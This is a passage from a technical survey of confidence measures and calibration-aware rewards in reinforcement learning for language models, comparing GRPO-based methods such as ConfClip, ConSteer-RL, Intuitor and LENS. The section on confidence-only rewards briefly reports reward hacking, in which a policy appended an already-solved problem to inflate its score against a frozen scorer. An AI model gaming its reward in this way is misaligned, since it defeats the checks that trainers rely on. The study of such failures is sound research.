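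Some comparisons are less favourable to the new loss. Supervised fine-tuning without reasoning had a lower ECE in nine of the twelve combinations, though it was less accurate. Isotonic regression, a simpler method that adjusts confidences after training to match the accuracy seen on held-out data, lowered plain GRPO's ECE on one moderation dataset to between 0.041 and 0.049. The new loss alone gave between 0.071 and 0.087, although combining the two gave the lowest figures. The researchers also used the test set to pick each model's best checkpoint, so all of these results are probably somewhat flattering.

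Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, where they trained a model to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. After reinforcement learning, the model usually stated its verdict in its reasoning before giving it as the answer, so it assigned the answer a probability near 1 whether it was right or wrong. Instead of using that probability as the confidence, they trained a second model to read the reasoning and judge the verdict. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports the problem in models that take both images and text, which tended to assign higher probability to wrong answers that their reasoning had mentioned more often.

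Measuring the answer's probability earlier may help. *PiCSAR* (2025) tracked it after each sentence of the reasoning and found that responses with a larger share of high-confidence sentences were more often correct. But it set the threshold for "high" using responses already known to be correct, so a user could not apply this retrospective analysis to a new question.

### Stated confidence and agreement

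Verbalised confidence doesn't require access to token probabilities. Ma and colleagues, for example, have the model write a number after its answer, behind a special marker. That number need not match the model's behaviour, and because the model samples it like any other text, the same answer can come with 0.9 one time and 0.7 the next. In Ma and colleagues' GRPO model, verbalised confidence was close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. It can improve a great deal, though, if a reward depends on it, as it does in Damani and colleagues' approach.

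Agreement is another option. The model answers the question several times, and the confidence in an answer is the share of attempts that reach it. This deals with the problem of early commitment, since in the example above it would give A a confidence of about 0.6. It also deals with differences in wording. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France like this:

| Response | Probability of this wording | Probability of this meaning |
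|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| "The French capital, Paris" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| "Lyon" | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If confidence is measured by the probability of an answer's wording, the wrong answer "Lyon" ranks above the third correct answer. Yu and colleagues grouped responses by meaning, which gives every correct version the same confidence. This grouping requires a reliable way to decide which answers mean the same thing, and that is easy for numbers but hard for essays.

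This measure requires several responses instead of one, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. If the true share is 0.5, an estimate from 16 responses will typically be off by about 0.125. GRPO already generates a group of responses for every prompt, so the measure requires no extra generation during training.

Agreement fails when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mallappa found that at least one of 16 attempts was right for 98% of problems, but the most common answer was right for only 91%. For the other 7%, the model produced the right answer at least once, but its most common answer was wrong. Fluent errors like these are hard to detect with any of the signals described so far, because each signal depends on what the model tends to write, including the number it gives for its own confidence.

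### Predictions from a critic or from hidden states

Another approach is to train a predictor on whether answers were right. PPO already has one, a second network called the critic. The critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction V and the reward R the response finally receives. The best prediction is then the average reward from that point on, which is the probability of success when the reward is 1 or 0.

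Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, keep the critic after training and use it as a confidence signal. Their tasks have numerical answers: the carbohydrates in a meal, and the price of a household appliance. In one version the reward is

R = 8 · exp( −error² / 200 )

and the confidence is the critic's prediction divided by 8. An error of 7.5 grams corresponds to a confidence of about 0.75, and an error of 30 grams to about 0.01. This is no longer the probability of being right. A confidence of 0.5 could mean that the answer is certainly about 12 grams off, or that it has an even chance of being exactly right or hopelessly wrong.

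The researchers tested whether discarding the least confident predictions removed the largest errors. The critic was the best signal overall on both tasks and for both model sizes, ahead of token probabilities and stated confidence. It also did better under a plain reward of 1 or 0, the setting closest to the maths experiments elsewhere in the field, and it held up when models trained on English meal descriptions were tested on descriptions in other languages. However, this test measures only how well confidence ranks the predictions, not whether a value such as 0.8 is well calibrated. The critic also had an advantage over signals without training of their own, because the researchers selected the checkpoint that scored best on the same measure in validation.

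Using this method with GRPO would mean bringing the critic back. A probe needs less compute. It is a small predictor, often linear, that estimates correctness from the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes offered a good balance between compute and performance. Critics and probes can in principle detect fluent mistakes, but only those resembling mistakes in their training data.

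### What each number is a probability of

Most of these signals are numbers between 0 and 1, which makes them look interchangeable. They refer to different events:

| Signal | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | The model produces exactly this wording |
| Geometric mean, over any window | The model produces a typical token of this wording |
| Probability of the answer token | The model gives this answer after this reasoning |
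| Ratio to a reference model | Nothing; it is the change in the probability of this wording |
| Agreement | Another attempt gives this answer |
| Stated confidence | Whatever the prompt asks about, usually that this answer is correct |
| Critic or probe after the response, trained on correctness | This answer is correct |
| Critic or probe before the response, trained on correctness | An attempt at this question succeeds |

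Only the last three rows concern correctness. The others describe what the model is likely to write, so they are useful as measures of confidence only to the extent that the model is more likely to write things that are true.

Even signals about correctness can estimate different quantities. Yang and colleagues distinguish the chance that a particular response is correct from the chance that the model succeeds on the question. A perfect judge would always put the first at 1 or 0, since the response is already right or wrong, while the second can be anywhere from 0 to 1. They tried to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts. The mean squared error was 0.154 using a perfect verdict on one response, 0.0005 using the model's true success rate, and 0.013 using an ordinary probe trained to predict that rate.

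In the standard group of four responses, two are correct. If that reflects the model's true success rate, its confidence in succeeding on the question should be 0.5 every time. Its confidence in each particular response should ideally be 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D. The 0.9 on the wrong response C is too high by either standard. The 0.6 on the correct response B is too high as a forecast for the question but too low as a judgement of the response, so the designer of a reward has to choose which kind of confidence to train before the reward can correct it.

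## Confidence inside the update and calibration as a separate target

After choosing how to measure confidence, a designer can use it to set the size of each update, or can try to train the model so that its confidence matches how often it is right. Both approaches can penalise confident errors heavily, so they are easy to mistake for each other.

### Where the confidence goes

Let z be the outcome of a response, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, let r be the same outcome coded as +1 or −1, and let c be the confidence. The simplest design multiplies the reward or the advantage by some function of the confidence:

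new reward = w(c) · r  or  new advantage = w(c) · A

*CONFCLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) weights the reward by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, while SCARL (Ke and colleagues) and CAPO (Wang and colleagues) modify the advantage.

Another design adds a scoring rule to the reward. RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, has the model write down its confidence and uses the Brier score:

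reward = z − (c − z)²

A calibration term can also stay out of the reward and act as an extra loss beside the policy objective:

loss = policy loss + λ · (c − z)²

Here λ sets the weight of the calibration term. The loss on the decision token in the previous section has this form, with cross-entropy in place of the squared difference. DCPO, the method of Ma and colleagues, instead uses a correctness reward to train the reasoning and answer tokens and a calibration reward to train the stated-confidence tokens. The last option is to train a separate predictor, such as a probe, to estimate z without changing the policy.

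In the standard group of four, weighting the reward and adding a scoring rule give similar results:

| Response | Outcome | Confidence | Weighted reward, c · r | Reward with scoring rule, z − (c − z)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | +0.90 | +0.99 |
| B | correct | 0.6 | +0.60 | +0.84 |
| C | wrong | 0.9 | −0.90 | −0.81 |
| D | wrong | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.36 |

The order is the same in both columns, with the confident error last. The columns differ only in which confidence would give the model the highest reward.

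### Three questions about a design

The methods differ in whether any term sets a target value for the confidence, whether a gradient flows through the confidence or the confidence is a fixed coefficient, and whether a perfectly calibrated model would be at the optimum.

| Design | Target value for confidence? | Gradient through confidence? | Calibrated model at the optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the reward or advantage | No | Usually not | No |
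| Scoring rule in the reward | Yes | Indirectly, by making some stated values more likely | Yes |
| Extra loss | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the policy objective pulls on the same probability |
| Separate rewards for separate tokens | Yes | Indirectly, at the confidence tokens | Yes, with a proper scoring rule |
| Separate predictor | Yes | Yes, within the predictor | Yes, for the predictor |
| Confidence as the whole reward | No, only "higher" | Usually not | No |

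For the optimum, suppose a model cannot tell apart a set of questions, of which 60% have the answer a and 40% the answer b. The most accurate policy always answers a, and its honest confidence is 0.6. The expected rewards for stating various confidences are:

| Stated confidence | Weighted reward | Reward with scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
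| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If an answer is right with probability p and the stated confidence is c, the expected weighted reward is (2p − 1)·c. This is linear in c, so it is highest at full confidence when p is above 0.5 and at zero confidence when p is below 0.5. The expected reward under the scoring rule is p² − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p.

You therefore can't reliably tell what a design trains from how integrated it looks. RLCR produces a single reward, which GRPO turns into one advantage shared by every token in the response, so its confidence term is as much a part of the update as a weight would be. But the reward still contains a calibration target. This calculation is for the expected reward, and Bereket and Leskovec showed that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the incentive. Some targets also don't specify a confidence value. The relative calibration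 that Wang and colleagues prefer specifies which of two confidences should be higher, but not what either should be.

When a model writes its confidence as text, software can't differentiate through the sampled number, so the policy gradient can only make the numbers that earned a high reward more likely. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the push on the logit of a stated value is proportional to the probability of that value, so training has little effect on values the model rarely writes. Training may therefore fail to produce a calibrated model even when calibration would maximise the reward. Suppose the right confidence is 0.6, and the model writes 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.6 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.6 is then about 25 times weaker than if it wrote the two equally often. This could happen in practice, because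 three models in the paper stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before training.

An extra loss on token probabilities doesn't have this problem, since it can raise the probability of a token the model never sampled. But the answer's probability then sets both how often the model gives that answer and how confident it is. In the example above, a policy with calibrated probabilities would answer a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time, and would be right 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always answered a. If q is the probability of answering a, the expected correctness reward is highest at q = 1 and the squared-error loss is lowest at q = 0.6. When the loss is added with weight λ, the optimum is q = 0.6 + 0.1/λ, capped at 1, which gives 0.7 for λ = 1 and complete certainty for λ = 0.25 or less. A model that writes its confidence separately can avoid this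 compromise by always answering a and stating 0.6.

### What a confidence weight optimises

The table lists a weight on the reward as having no calibrated optimum, but the straight-line argument applies only to stated confidence. When the confidence comes from the response's own probability, the policy can't change its confidence without also changing how likely it is to give that response. The derivation below is original to this report.

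Suppose the weight is the probability of the response raised to a power k, and the software treats it as a constant (programmers say the weight is detached). The responses come from the current policy, all have the same length, and there is no baseline or normalisation. The expected update is

g = Σ π(y) · R(y) · π(y)ᵏ · ∇log π(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Since π(y)·∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y), this is the same as

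g = Σ R(y) · π(y)ᵏ · ∇π(y) = ∇ [ Σ R(y) · π(y)¹⁺ᵏ / (1 + k) ]

So the policy does gradient ascent on the sum of R · p^(1 + k) / (1 + k), where p is the probability. When k = 0, this is the ordinary expected reward. The objective has no calibration condition because none of its terms compares a probability with a rate of correctness.

Because of the power, the objective is higher when the policy concentrates its probability on fewer correct responses. With k = 1 and two correct responses that each have a reward of 1, the objective is (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25 if the policy produces each half the time, and 0.5 if it always produces one of them. Both policies score the same under the plain correctness reward, so Ma and colleagues' Proposition 4.1, which is false for that reward, becomes true once the weight is added. For wrong responses with a reward of −1, the penalty shrinks as the policy spreads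 the same amount of probability over more of them.

The coding of the reward also starts to matter, as it did not in plain GRPO. Return to the questions where a is right 60% of the time, and let k = 1 again. With rewards of 1 and 0, the objective is

½ · [ 0.6q² + 0.4(1 − q)² ]

and its slope is q − 0.4. A calibrated policy, at q = 0.6, therefore moves towards certainty. A policy that starts below 0.4 moves the other way and ends up always answering b, although a is right more often. With rewards of +1 and −1 the slope is 0.2 everywhere, so the policy moves towards a from any starting point.

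The result still holds when some of the assumptions change. If the weight is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, k is 1/n for a response of n tokens. The exponent for a 1,000-token response is then only 1.001, but two such responses can still have weights of 0.80 and 0.95 because the probabilities of whole responses differ by many orders of magnitude. If lengths vary, each response has its own exponent. Subtracting a constant baseline after weighting leaves the expected update unchanged, while subtracting it before weighting replaces R with R minus the baseline. The simple formula no longer holds after dividing by the group's standard deviation.

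Letting the gradient flow through the weight would not help either. The full gradient of the expected weighted reward is 1 + k times the detached gradient and points in the same direction. Detaching the confidence makes the step smaller but does not remove the incentive to concentrate.

### When confidence is the whole reward

Some methods drop the check on correctness and reward confidence alone, which saves the cost of collecting answers. In the formula above this means setting R to 1 for every response. For k = 1, the logit of response y then changes in proportion to

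π(y) · (π(y) − S)

where S is the sum of all the squared probabilities. Take the policy from earlier in which two correct responses, a and b, have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a wrong one has 0.3. S is 0.38, so the three logits change by +0.060, −0.036 and −0.024. The correct response b loses more than the wrong one. Had the response with probability 0.5 been the wrong one, it would have gained just as much.

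Intuitor and RENT, the best-known methods of this kind, use the whole distribution over the next token, pₜ, and not just the probability of the token the model chose. Their rewards are:

Intuitor: (1/n) · Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ)  RENT: −(1/n) · Σ H(pₜ)

Intuitor's reward, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and it has no upper limit. RENT's reward is negative entropy, which reaches its maximum of zero when one token has all the probability. In a vocabulary of four tokens, raising the most likely token's probability from 0.97 to 0.997, with the rest shared equally among the other three, raises self-certainty from 2.1 to 3.8 but RENT's reward only from −0.17 to −0.02.

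Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor and compared it with GRPO on the same maths problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, the accuracies were:

| | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% |
| GRPO after 10 updates | 75.8% | 59.6% |
| Intuitor after 10 updates | 81.1% | 61.8% |
| GRPO at the end | 82.6% | 63.6% |
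| Intuitor at the end | 79.2% | 61.2% |

It is surprising that a model can improve this much without seeing any answers. However, Intuitor made all its progress within ten updates, while GRPO kept improving. Intuitor also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where it reached 15.3%, compared with 8.5% for GRPO and 9.3% before training. But this gain depended on the KL penalty. When β was 0.0001 instead of 0.005, accuracy was 9.0%, and when β was zero, it was 8.1%.

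Other confidence rewards failed outright in the same paper. Under an entropy reward like RENT's, a 1.5-billion-parameter model eventually produced the same character for every prompt. Rewarding the summed log-probability made responses very short, and rewarding the average log-probability made them too long. Using self-certainty directly as a loss raised accuracy at first and then led to collapse. Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring responses with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score but ruined its accuracy.

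They saw no such exploitation when the scorer changed along with the policy. But their main run lasted only about 59 updates, which is one pass over 7,500 problems at 128 per update. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained for longer in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. They compared five rewards that need no answers, including self-certainty and token entropy, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Performance eventually declined with all five, though self-certainty was among the slowest to decline and did not collapse within one pass over the data. Majority voting, which rewards a response for giving the group's most common answer, at first did as well as training on true answers, or better. Later its reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

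He et al. explain this as sharpening, in which training strengthens the answers that the model already finds most probable. They prove that under majority voting the probability of the initially most probable answer goes to 1, provided that this answer stays the most probable and every update makes progress. On four problems, its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% in 50 updates. Their proof uses a KL penalty relative to the latest policy, which slows the process but can't stop it. A penalty relative to the original model would leave some probability on other answers.

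The paper claims that all such rewards lead to sharpening, but its general argument is a sketch that leaves out self-certainty and assumes that a more likely response always earns a higher reward. That assumption fails for rewards that average over tokens, which can rank a less likely response above a more likely one when their lengths differ, as in the previous section. For most of these rewards, then, the evidence is experimental. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. The correctness of its most likely answer changed on only three problems, and on one of those it went from right to wrong.

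Sharpening can still raise accuracy if the model's most probable answers are usually right. It can even help on problems outside the training set: when He and colleagues trained a model on six problems where the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. This may be why these rewards often work early in training.

Self-certainty is also an average, so it can be high even when the model is unsure of some tokens. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) found that, late in training, self-certainty varied more from token to token within a response under Intuitor than under the paper's own method. In one example, Intuitor's average rose from 93.74 at the best checkpoint to 101.60 at the last, and the answer was still wrong.

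The same rise and fall occurs in robotics. *Trust Your Instincts* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In 2,000 simulated attempts, those with a higher average log-probability were more likely to succeed, which suggested using that average as the reward. With this reward, success on a set of long tasks rose from 86.5% to about 90% around epoch 60, then levelled off and fell to 84% or 85%.

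Chen and colleagues blame the ranking of successful attempts against one another. Even when every attempt in a group succeeds, a confidence reward makes the less confident ones less likely. This explains wasted updates better than performance falling below its starting point, since shifting probability from one successful attempt to another shouldn't cause failures by itself.

Their own method, T²VLA, uses confidence only to select reference attempts, then rewards the robot for moving in a similar way. It succeeded on 95.3% of attempts at the long tasks, compared with 98.5% for an earlier method that used the simulator's success signal. Confidence only has to rank the attempts, and its correlation with success on a different set of tasks rose from 0.58 to 0.86 over 200 training steps. But the references have to be good. When the model had seen only one demonstration of each long task, training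 lowered its success rate from 17.3% to 11.0%.

One way to limit these risks is to use confidence rewards only where nothing better is available. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses verified answers for the examples that have them and applies signals such as Intuitor's only to the rest.

Adding confidence to a correctness reward is less helpful than it sounds. Zhao and colleagues averaged the advantages from Intuitor and GRPO, and accuracy on MATH500 was 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% of GRPO alone. The group of four suggests why. If one normalises the confidences as GRPO normalises rewards, 0.9 becomes +1 and 0.6 becomes −1, and the averages are:

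| Response | Outcome | GRPO advantage | Confidence advantage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct, 0.9 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | correct, 0.6 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | wrong, 0.9 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| D | wrong, 0.6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The confident error gets no penalty, while the tentative one gets the full penalty. For confident errors to be penalised more heavily, confidence must raise the reward for right answers and lower it for wrong ones. Multiplying confidence by a reward of +1 or −1 does this, but adding it to the reward does not.

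## Rewards that rise or fall with confidence

Multiplying a reward of +1 or −1 by the model's confidence gives confident correct answers the highest reward and confident errors the lowest. ConfClip and ConSteer-RL build on this idea, and both report small gains in accuracy. But a reward linear in confidence doesn't encourage the model's confidence to match its chance of being correct, and it can encourage wrong answers when GRPO compares the responses in a group.

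### An early version for human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the policy's responses. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) paired identical responses, attaching a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. Reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score, even when the response was the worse of an original pair. Training a policy against such a model should therefore make it claim high confidence more often.

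They proposed two remedies, neither of which needs known answers. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. PPO-C keeps the reward model and changes the calculation. It removes the stated confidence s (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) from the response, obtains a score r̂ for what remains, and compares it with Δ, a running average of earlier scores:

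reward = r̂ + w · (r̂ − Δ) · (s − 0.5)

With w = 2, the paper's setting, this simplifies to Δ + 2s · (r̂ − Δ). PPO-C thus multiplies confidence by a verdict, which is how far the response scores above or below the average instead of +1 or −1. A response that scores one point above the average earns 1.8 points more than the average at a confidence of 0.9, and 0.2 points more at a confidence of 0.1. A response that scores one point below the average earns less than the average by the same amounts. At zero confidence, every response earns the average, however bad it is.

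Both methods reduced calibration error. On GSM8K, PPO-M cut the ECE of Llama3-8B by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7, compared with PPO using the original reward model. The effect on ranking is less clear, although Leng and colleagues describe AUC as consistently higher. On CommonsenseQA, when Llama3-8B answered without writing out its reasoning, ECE was 0.173 with ordinary PPO and 0.046 with PPO-C, but AUC was 0.58 with both. On SciQ, a set of science questions, PPO-C had about half the ECE of PPO but a lower AUC (0.589 compared with 0.651). One would expect this pattern if training mostly lowered the model's confidence across all answers.

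Later, *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) and the RLCR method of Damani and colleagues kept the stated confidence but replaced the linear formula with a proper scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues considered stated confidence too unreliable, so in ConfClip they kept the linear formula but took the confidence from token probabilities.

### ConfClip and ConSteer-RL

ConfClip defines confidence s as the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. The reward is +s for a correct answer and −s for a wrong one. Wrong answers need a negative reward because the usual reward of 0 would stay 0 when multiplied by the confidence. Zhang and colleagues compare the model to a student. A correct answer given with little confidence is probably a lucky guess and deserves less credit, while a confident wrong answer suggests a serious misunderstanding.

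The method then clips the reward, which differs from PPO's clipping of probability ratios. With ε = 0.2, rewards for correct answers lie between 0.8 and 1, and rewards for wrong answers between −1 and −0.8. Any confidence below 0.8 therefore counts as 0.8.

ConSteer-RL, from Miao and colleagues, starts with a base reward of +1 or −1 and adds a smaller term:

reward if correct = 1 + λ · β · c
reward if wrong = −1 − λ · α · c

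Here c is again the geometric mean of the token probabilities, optionally spread out with the constant T described earlier. The coefficient β sets the bonus for confident successes, α sets the penalty for confident errors, and λ scales both. All the experiments used α = β = 0.5 and λ = 0.3. Because α equals β, these settings reduce the reward to the base reward multiplied by 1 + 0.15c, so ConSteer-RL is the same kind of design as ConfClip with a smaller weight on confidence. The most confident response can receive 1.25 times as much reward as the least confident one in ConfClip, and 1.15 times as much in ConSteer-RL.

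In the standard group of four, the advantages after GRPO's normalisation are (with T = 1):

| Response | GRPO | ConfClip without the clip | ConfClip | ConSteer-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct, 0.9 | +1 | +1.18 | +1.06 | +1.02 |
| B, correct, 0.6 | +1 | +0.78 | +0.94 | +0.98 |
| C, wrong, 0.9 | −1 | −1.18 | −1.06 | −1.02 |
| D, wrong, 0.6 | −1 | −0.78 | −0.94 | −0.98 |

Without the clip, the confident error gets one and a half times the penalty of the tentative one. The clip reduces this to about 1.13 times, and in ConSteer-RL the difference is 4%. Real groups usually vary even less than this one. Most of the Qwen3 responses that Miao and colleagues measured had a confidence between 0.9 and 1 at T = 1, and over that range ConSteer-RL's reward for a correct answer rises only from 1.135 to 1.15.

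Both methods also assume that more confident responses to the same problem tend to have sounder reasoning. Mallappa's test of a small model gives some reason to doubt this, because average token confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong responses once the effect of length was removed.

### Why a linear reward does not calibrate

Suppose first that the model can state any confidence q it likes, and that its answer is right with probability p. As the previous section showed, a reward of +q or −q pays q(2p − 1) on average, so the best q is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below it. In ConSteer-RL, the part of the expected reward that depends on q is

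λ · q · [ βp − α(1 − p) ]

This is also a straight line in q, sloping upwards when p is above α/(α + β) and downwards when p is below it. The threshold is 0.5 when α = β, and tripling α from there moves it to 0.75. A harsher penalty therefore makes the model switch to low confidence at a higher p, but on either side of the threshold the best q is still an extreme. PPO-C has the same property, with the threshold at the average score. ConfClip's clip flattens the line below q = 0.8, so a model that is right 30% of the time would get the same expected reward for stating 0.8 as for stating 0.1.

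Suppose a model can distinguish two equally common kinds of question, and is right 90% of the time on one and 60% of the time on the other. Under a linear reward with a threshold of 0.5, it maximises its expected reward by claiming complete certainty on both, which hides the difference between them and gives an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5. Honest confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 would give an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.70.

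There is a simple test for whether a pair of rewards avoids this. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward is p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q), and for honesty to be optimal its slope must be zero at q = p, whatever p is:

p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p) = 0

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that this condition, together with f never falling and g never rising, is what makes honest confidence optimal. They add a further condition to remove any incentive for the model to answer wrongly on purpose. For ConSteer-RL's confidence term, the left-hand side is proportional to βp − α(1 − p), which is zero only at the threshold, so the pair fails the first condition.

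Tan and colleagues show that the reward for correct answers can stay linear, at q, if the reward for wrong ones changes to q + ln(1 − q). A wrong answer then receives −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. Raising the confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 gains 0.09 if the answer is right and loses 2.21 if it is wrong, so the model should do it only when it is almost sure. A linear penalty can't produce this effect because it increases at the same rate throughout.

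ConfClip and ConSteer-RL give the model less freedom to choose its confidence, because they compute it from token probabilities. The model can still change its confidence by wording the same answer more or less predictably. When the confidence is the probability of the response itself, the update tends to concentrate probability on a few responses, as derived in the previous section.

*SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among a fixed set of options, gives an instructive contrast. Its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the probability the model gave to the option it chose. If π is that probability and z the outcome, the expected update is

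Σ π · (z − π) · ∇log π = Σ (z − π) · ∇π = −½ ∇ Σ (π − z)²

where the sums run over the options. The update therefore reduces the Brier score. A correct choice made with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.1, while one made with a probability of 0.6 earns 0.4. Wrong choices cost more the more probable they were, as in ConfClip, but the reward for correct ones goes the opposite way. Crediting confident successes more heavily makes sense as a way to strengthen good reasoning, but when confidence is the answer's own probability it works against calibration. In three runs, *SanSi*'s reward gave ECEs of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for supervised training, with similar accuracy.

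### How a hesitant wrong answer can gain

The penalties in ConfClip always make a wrong answer's reward negative. GRPO, however, turns rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's average, and in a group of mostly wrong answers that average can be negative too. Consider one correct response with a confidence of 0.9 and three wrong ones, two confident and one very hesitant:

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Reward after the clip | Advantage after the clip |
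|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.9 | +0.9 | +1.55 | +0.9 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.88 | −0.9 | −0.62 |
| Wrong, 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.88 | −0.9 | −0.62 |
| Wrong, 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.20 | −0.8 | −0.49 |

Without the clip, the average reward is −0.25. The hesitant wrong answer gets −0.1, which is above average, so the update makes it more likely. With the clip, it gets −0.8, which is below the new average of −0.425, so its advantage is negative again.

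Several low-confidence wrong answers can together receive more advantage than a correct one. In a group of seven with one correct answer at confidence 0.4, three wrong answers at 0.9 and three wrong answers at 0.1, the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.59 without the clip. The three low-confidence wrong answers get +0.56 each, or +1.68 in total. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse they saw on problems that were hard for the model to this effect. Early in training, most answers in a group were wrong, and the policy drifted towards low-confidence wrong answers because they were penalised least.

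The clip does not always prevent a wrong answer from getting a positive advantage, even when the group contains a correct answer. In the worst case, the correct response earns 0.8, one wrong response earns −0.8 and all the others earn −1, so the average reward in a group of G is −(G − 2)/G. The wrong response at −0.8 gets a positive advantage if this average is below −0.8, which can happen only when G is more than 10. ConfClip's experiments used groups of 7 for the smaller model, which is too few for this to happen. They used groups of 14 for the larger model, where it can happen only if the other wrong answers have an average confidence above about 0.93.

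ConSteer-RL uses groups of eight responses, and at that size it needs no clip for mixed groups. Rewards for wrong answers lie between −1 and −1.15. If at least one response is correct, the group's average is never lower than about −0.88, so every wrong answer stays below average. Other methods instead apply confidence to the advantage after normalisation, so that the weight can't change the advantage's sign.

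### Groups with no correct answer

Under plain GRPO, a group of wrong answers produces no update, because all the rewards are equal. Once the rewards depend on confidence, they differ, and the least confident wrong answer is above the average by definition. Suppose four wrong answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5:

| | Rewards | Distance from the average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
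| Without the clip | −0.9, −0.9, −0.9, −0.5 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, +0.3 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| With the clip | −0.9, −0.9, −0.9, −0.8 | −0.025, −0.025, −0.025, +0.075 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

The clip makes both the differences and the standard deviation four times smaller, so the division cancels the change. The hesitant wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73 with or without the clip. Plain GRPO gives the same advantage to the only correct response in a group of four, so the update encourages this wrong answer as strongly as it would that correct one. ConSteer-RL's milder weights would give the same result, apart from the effect of a tiny constant it adds to avoid dividing by zero.

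Dropping the division would help because the advantages would then reflect the sizes of the rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* points out for a related reward. The hesitant answer would get +0.3 without the clip and +0.075 with it.

The clip keeps ConfClip's training stable, probably because it sets a point below which lowering the confidence of a wrong answer no longer raises the reward. Without the clip, a wrong answer at 0.01 earns a higher reward than one at 0.1, so the policy can keep lowering its confidence indefinitely. With the clip, all wrong answers below 0.8 earn the same reward, and a group made up entirely of such answers has zero advantages.

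Miao and colleagues discard these groups using dynamic sampling, the mechanism from *DAPO* that keeps only prompts with both right and wrong answers. They use it specifically to stop hesitant wrong answers from being reinforced in groups where every answer is wrong. It also stops training from suppressing correct responses in groups where every answer is right, because the least confident answer there would get a negative advantage.

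Groups with no correct answer waste computation. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of 16 answers. Nearly 45% of the groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% still contained none at the end. Their method, LENS, keeps these groups and uses confidence to tell the wrong answers apart.

LENS treats the policy as a predictor of correctness. It takes the chance that a response is correct to be π/D, where π is the response's probability and D depends on the question's difficulty. Fitting this predictor by maximum likelihood gives the usual policy gradient for correct responses, plus a penalty of π/(D − π) for wrong ones. This penalty equals the predicted odds that the response is correct, so it is 1 when the predicted chance is 0.5 and 9 when it is 0.9. In practice, Feng and colleagues replace π with the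 geometric mean of the token probabilities and make D at least twice the largest such value in the group, which caps the penalty at 1. They also divide the penalty by G so that a wrong answer cannot get a positive advantage in a group with a correct one.

When every answer in a group is wrong, LENS subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it gives the group a quarter of the usual weight. Of the four answers above, the three confident ones each get a penalty of 0.25, and the hesitant one gets a penalty of about 0.10. The hesitant answer's effective advantage is about +0.03, one sixtieth of what it would get in ConfClip.

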